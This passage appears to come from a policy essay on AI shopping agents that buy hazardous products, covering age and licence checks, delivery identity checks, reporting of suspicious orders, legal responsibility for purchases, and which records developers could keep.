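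Shimizu and colleagues found that people disagree about when an agent should ask, and that a model can learn an individual's preference from a few dozen of their decisions. This approach suits ordinary products better than hazardous ones, because a person in crisis could switch off the question that might have slowed them down. Users therefore shouldn't be able to turn off the handover to a shop for the most dangerous products. Even so, a handover does little to stop someone who has already decided. For that person, the developer has to rely on the conversation. If it contains clear signs of danger, the agent should decline the order and offer help instead of handing it over.

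**Verified age or licence.** An account holder may be an adult while the person typing is 15. Payment companies are building ways to prove that a customer authorized an agent's purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the approved merchants, spending limits and final transaction in signed documents called mandates, and Mastercard has a comparable scheme. Visa's scheme helps merchants tell legitimate agents from other automated traffic. None of these schemes proves that the customer may legally buy the product. Brannon points out that the seller still has to link the order to a check on the person.

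Britain's strictest controls are the least weakened when an AI agent makes the purchase. An agent can't hold a poisons licence or match the photo on a passport, so a pharmacist who follows the normal procedure will insist on dealing with the licence holder. A digital licence could one day let an agent prove that its user may buy a given amount, but the Home Office would have to keep the user's remaining allowance up to date. So few people buy these substances that saving them a few minutes wouldn't justify removing the conversation with the pharmacist. Age checks are easier to automate, but they don't protect adults.

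**Identity checks on delivery.** Even when the seller never meets the buyer, the courier meets whoever receives the parcel. Britain's ban on delivering listed corrosives to homes applies whether a person or an assistant placed the order. For other restricted products, the seller can require the courier to check that an adult, or the named buyer, receives the parcel. Brannon advises returning alcohol orders to the seller when a check fails, and the same rule would be easy to adopt for chemicals.

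A check at the door can catch a teenager who used a parent's account, but a courier has neither the time nor the training to find out whether an adult is in danger. The days before delivery may be more useful, because an agent that placed an order could cancel it if the same user later said something alarming. The developer would have to keep the order linked to the conversation, and the shop would have to accept late cancellations. No shop could do this alone, because the warning sign would come after the sale.

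**Reports of suspicious orders.** When a user has stated a harmful purpose, an agent's developer could report the order more accurately than a shop could. But most conversations contain nothing so clear, and each false alarm would mean reporting a harmless person, perhaps with extracts from a private conversation. Users who knew this might stop telling agents why they wanted a product, and the developer would lose the evidence that made the agent safer than a shop.

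In most doubtful cases, the agent can ask a question, show a warning or decline to place the order, and the developer does not need to report the conversation to anyone. Reports make more sense when a user has described a plan to hurt somebody else, because a person turned away by one agent can look for another. For a person in crisis, pausing the order and offering help would probably do more good than a report.

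### Who is the buyer, and who must report

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't own the product it orders, and the buyer is most naturally the user. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets a person's software form a contract even if no human reviews the deal. The drafters had much simpler programs in mind, and a court may still have to decide what happens when a customer asks for a cleaner and the agent orders an industrial chemical the customer would never have chosen.

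In Britain, owning a regulated substance without a licence is a crime, so an agent that buys one by mistake could cause serious trouble for the user. A user who asked for the strongest available product might receive one from an overseas seller without knowing that the law restricted it. Software is better suited than shoppers to checking the official lists, so the developer could prevent this by having the agent check them before it orders.

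It is harder to say who must report a suspicious order. The shop that supplies a regulated or reportable substance clearly must, but when an agent places the order, the shop may not see most of what would have made it look suspicious. Whether the developer must also report it may depend on how the sale takes place. A chatbot with its own checkout for outside merchants seems to count as an online marketplace under the 2023 Regulations, so its developer would have to report suspicious transactions. If the agent only visits the merchant's website, the merchant is selling through its own software, and the developer probably isn't operating a marketplace.

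Neither reading appears to have reached a court. If both are right, OpenAI's move from Instant Checkout to merchants' own checkouts may have weakened the case for a reporting duty on OpenAI, even though a customer's conversation with ChatGPT can still reveal why they want the product. The shop would have the duty but would not see that conversation.

The government could make clear that a company whose agent places or prepares an order has the same duty as a marketplace when the user reveals a plan to harm others. The duty would have to cover only what the user tells the agent in connection with the purchase, or developers might feel obliged to search years of unrelated conversations. A separate rule for self-harm should require the agent to stop and offer help.

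A developer may face a negligence claim even without such a rule. In *Scott v. Amazon*, the families rely on what Amazon allegedly knew about its buyers in general. If a user told an agent that he planned to eat a chemical and the agent then ordered it, the developer would have had far more specific information. The developer would also have taken part in the purchase, which would make it difficult to defend the order as mere advice.

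Evidence would be easier to obtain than in the bromism case, where nobody had the chat log. But De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that a signed mandate doesn't show whether the basket matched the customer's request, and that the agent may hold the only record of what the shop's page said at the time. To learn whether a warning reached the user, an investigator would need the listing, the agent's summary of it and the screen on which the user approved the order. Developers could keep those three items for each hazardous purchase for 18 months, as British sellers do with their records of business customers. They wouldn't need to keep the rest of the conversation.
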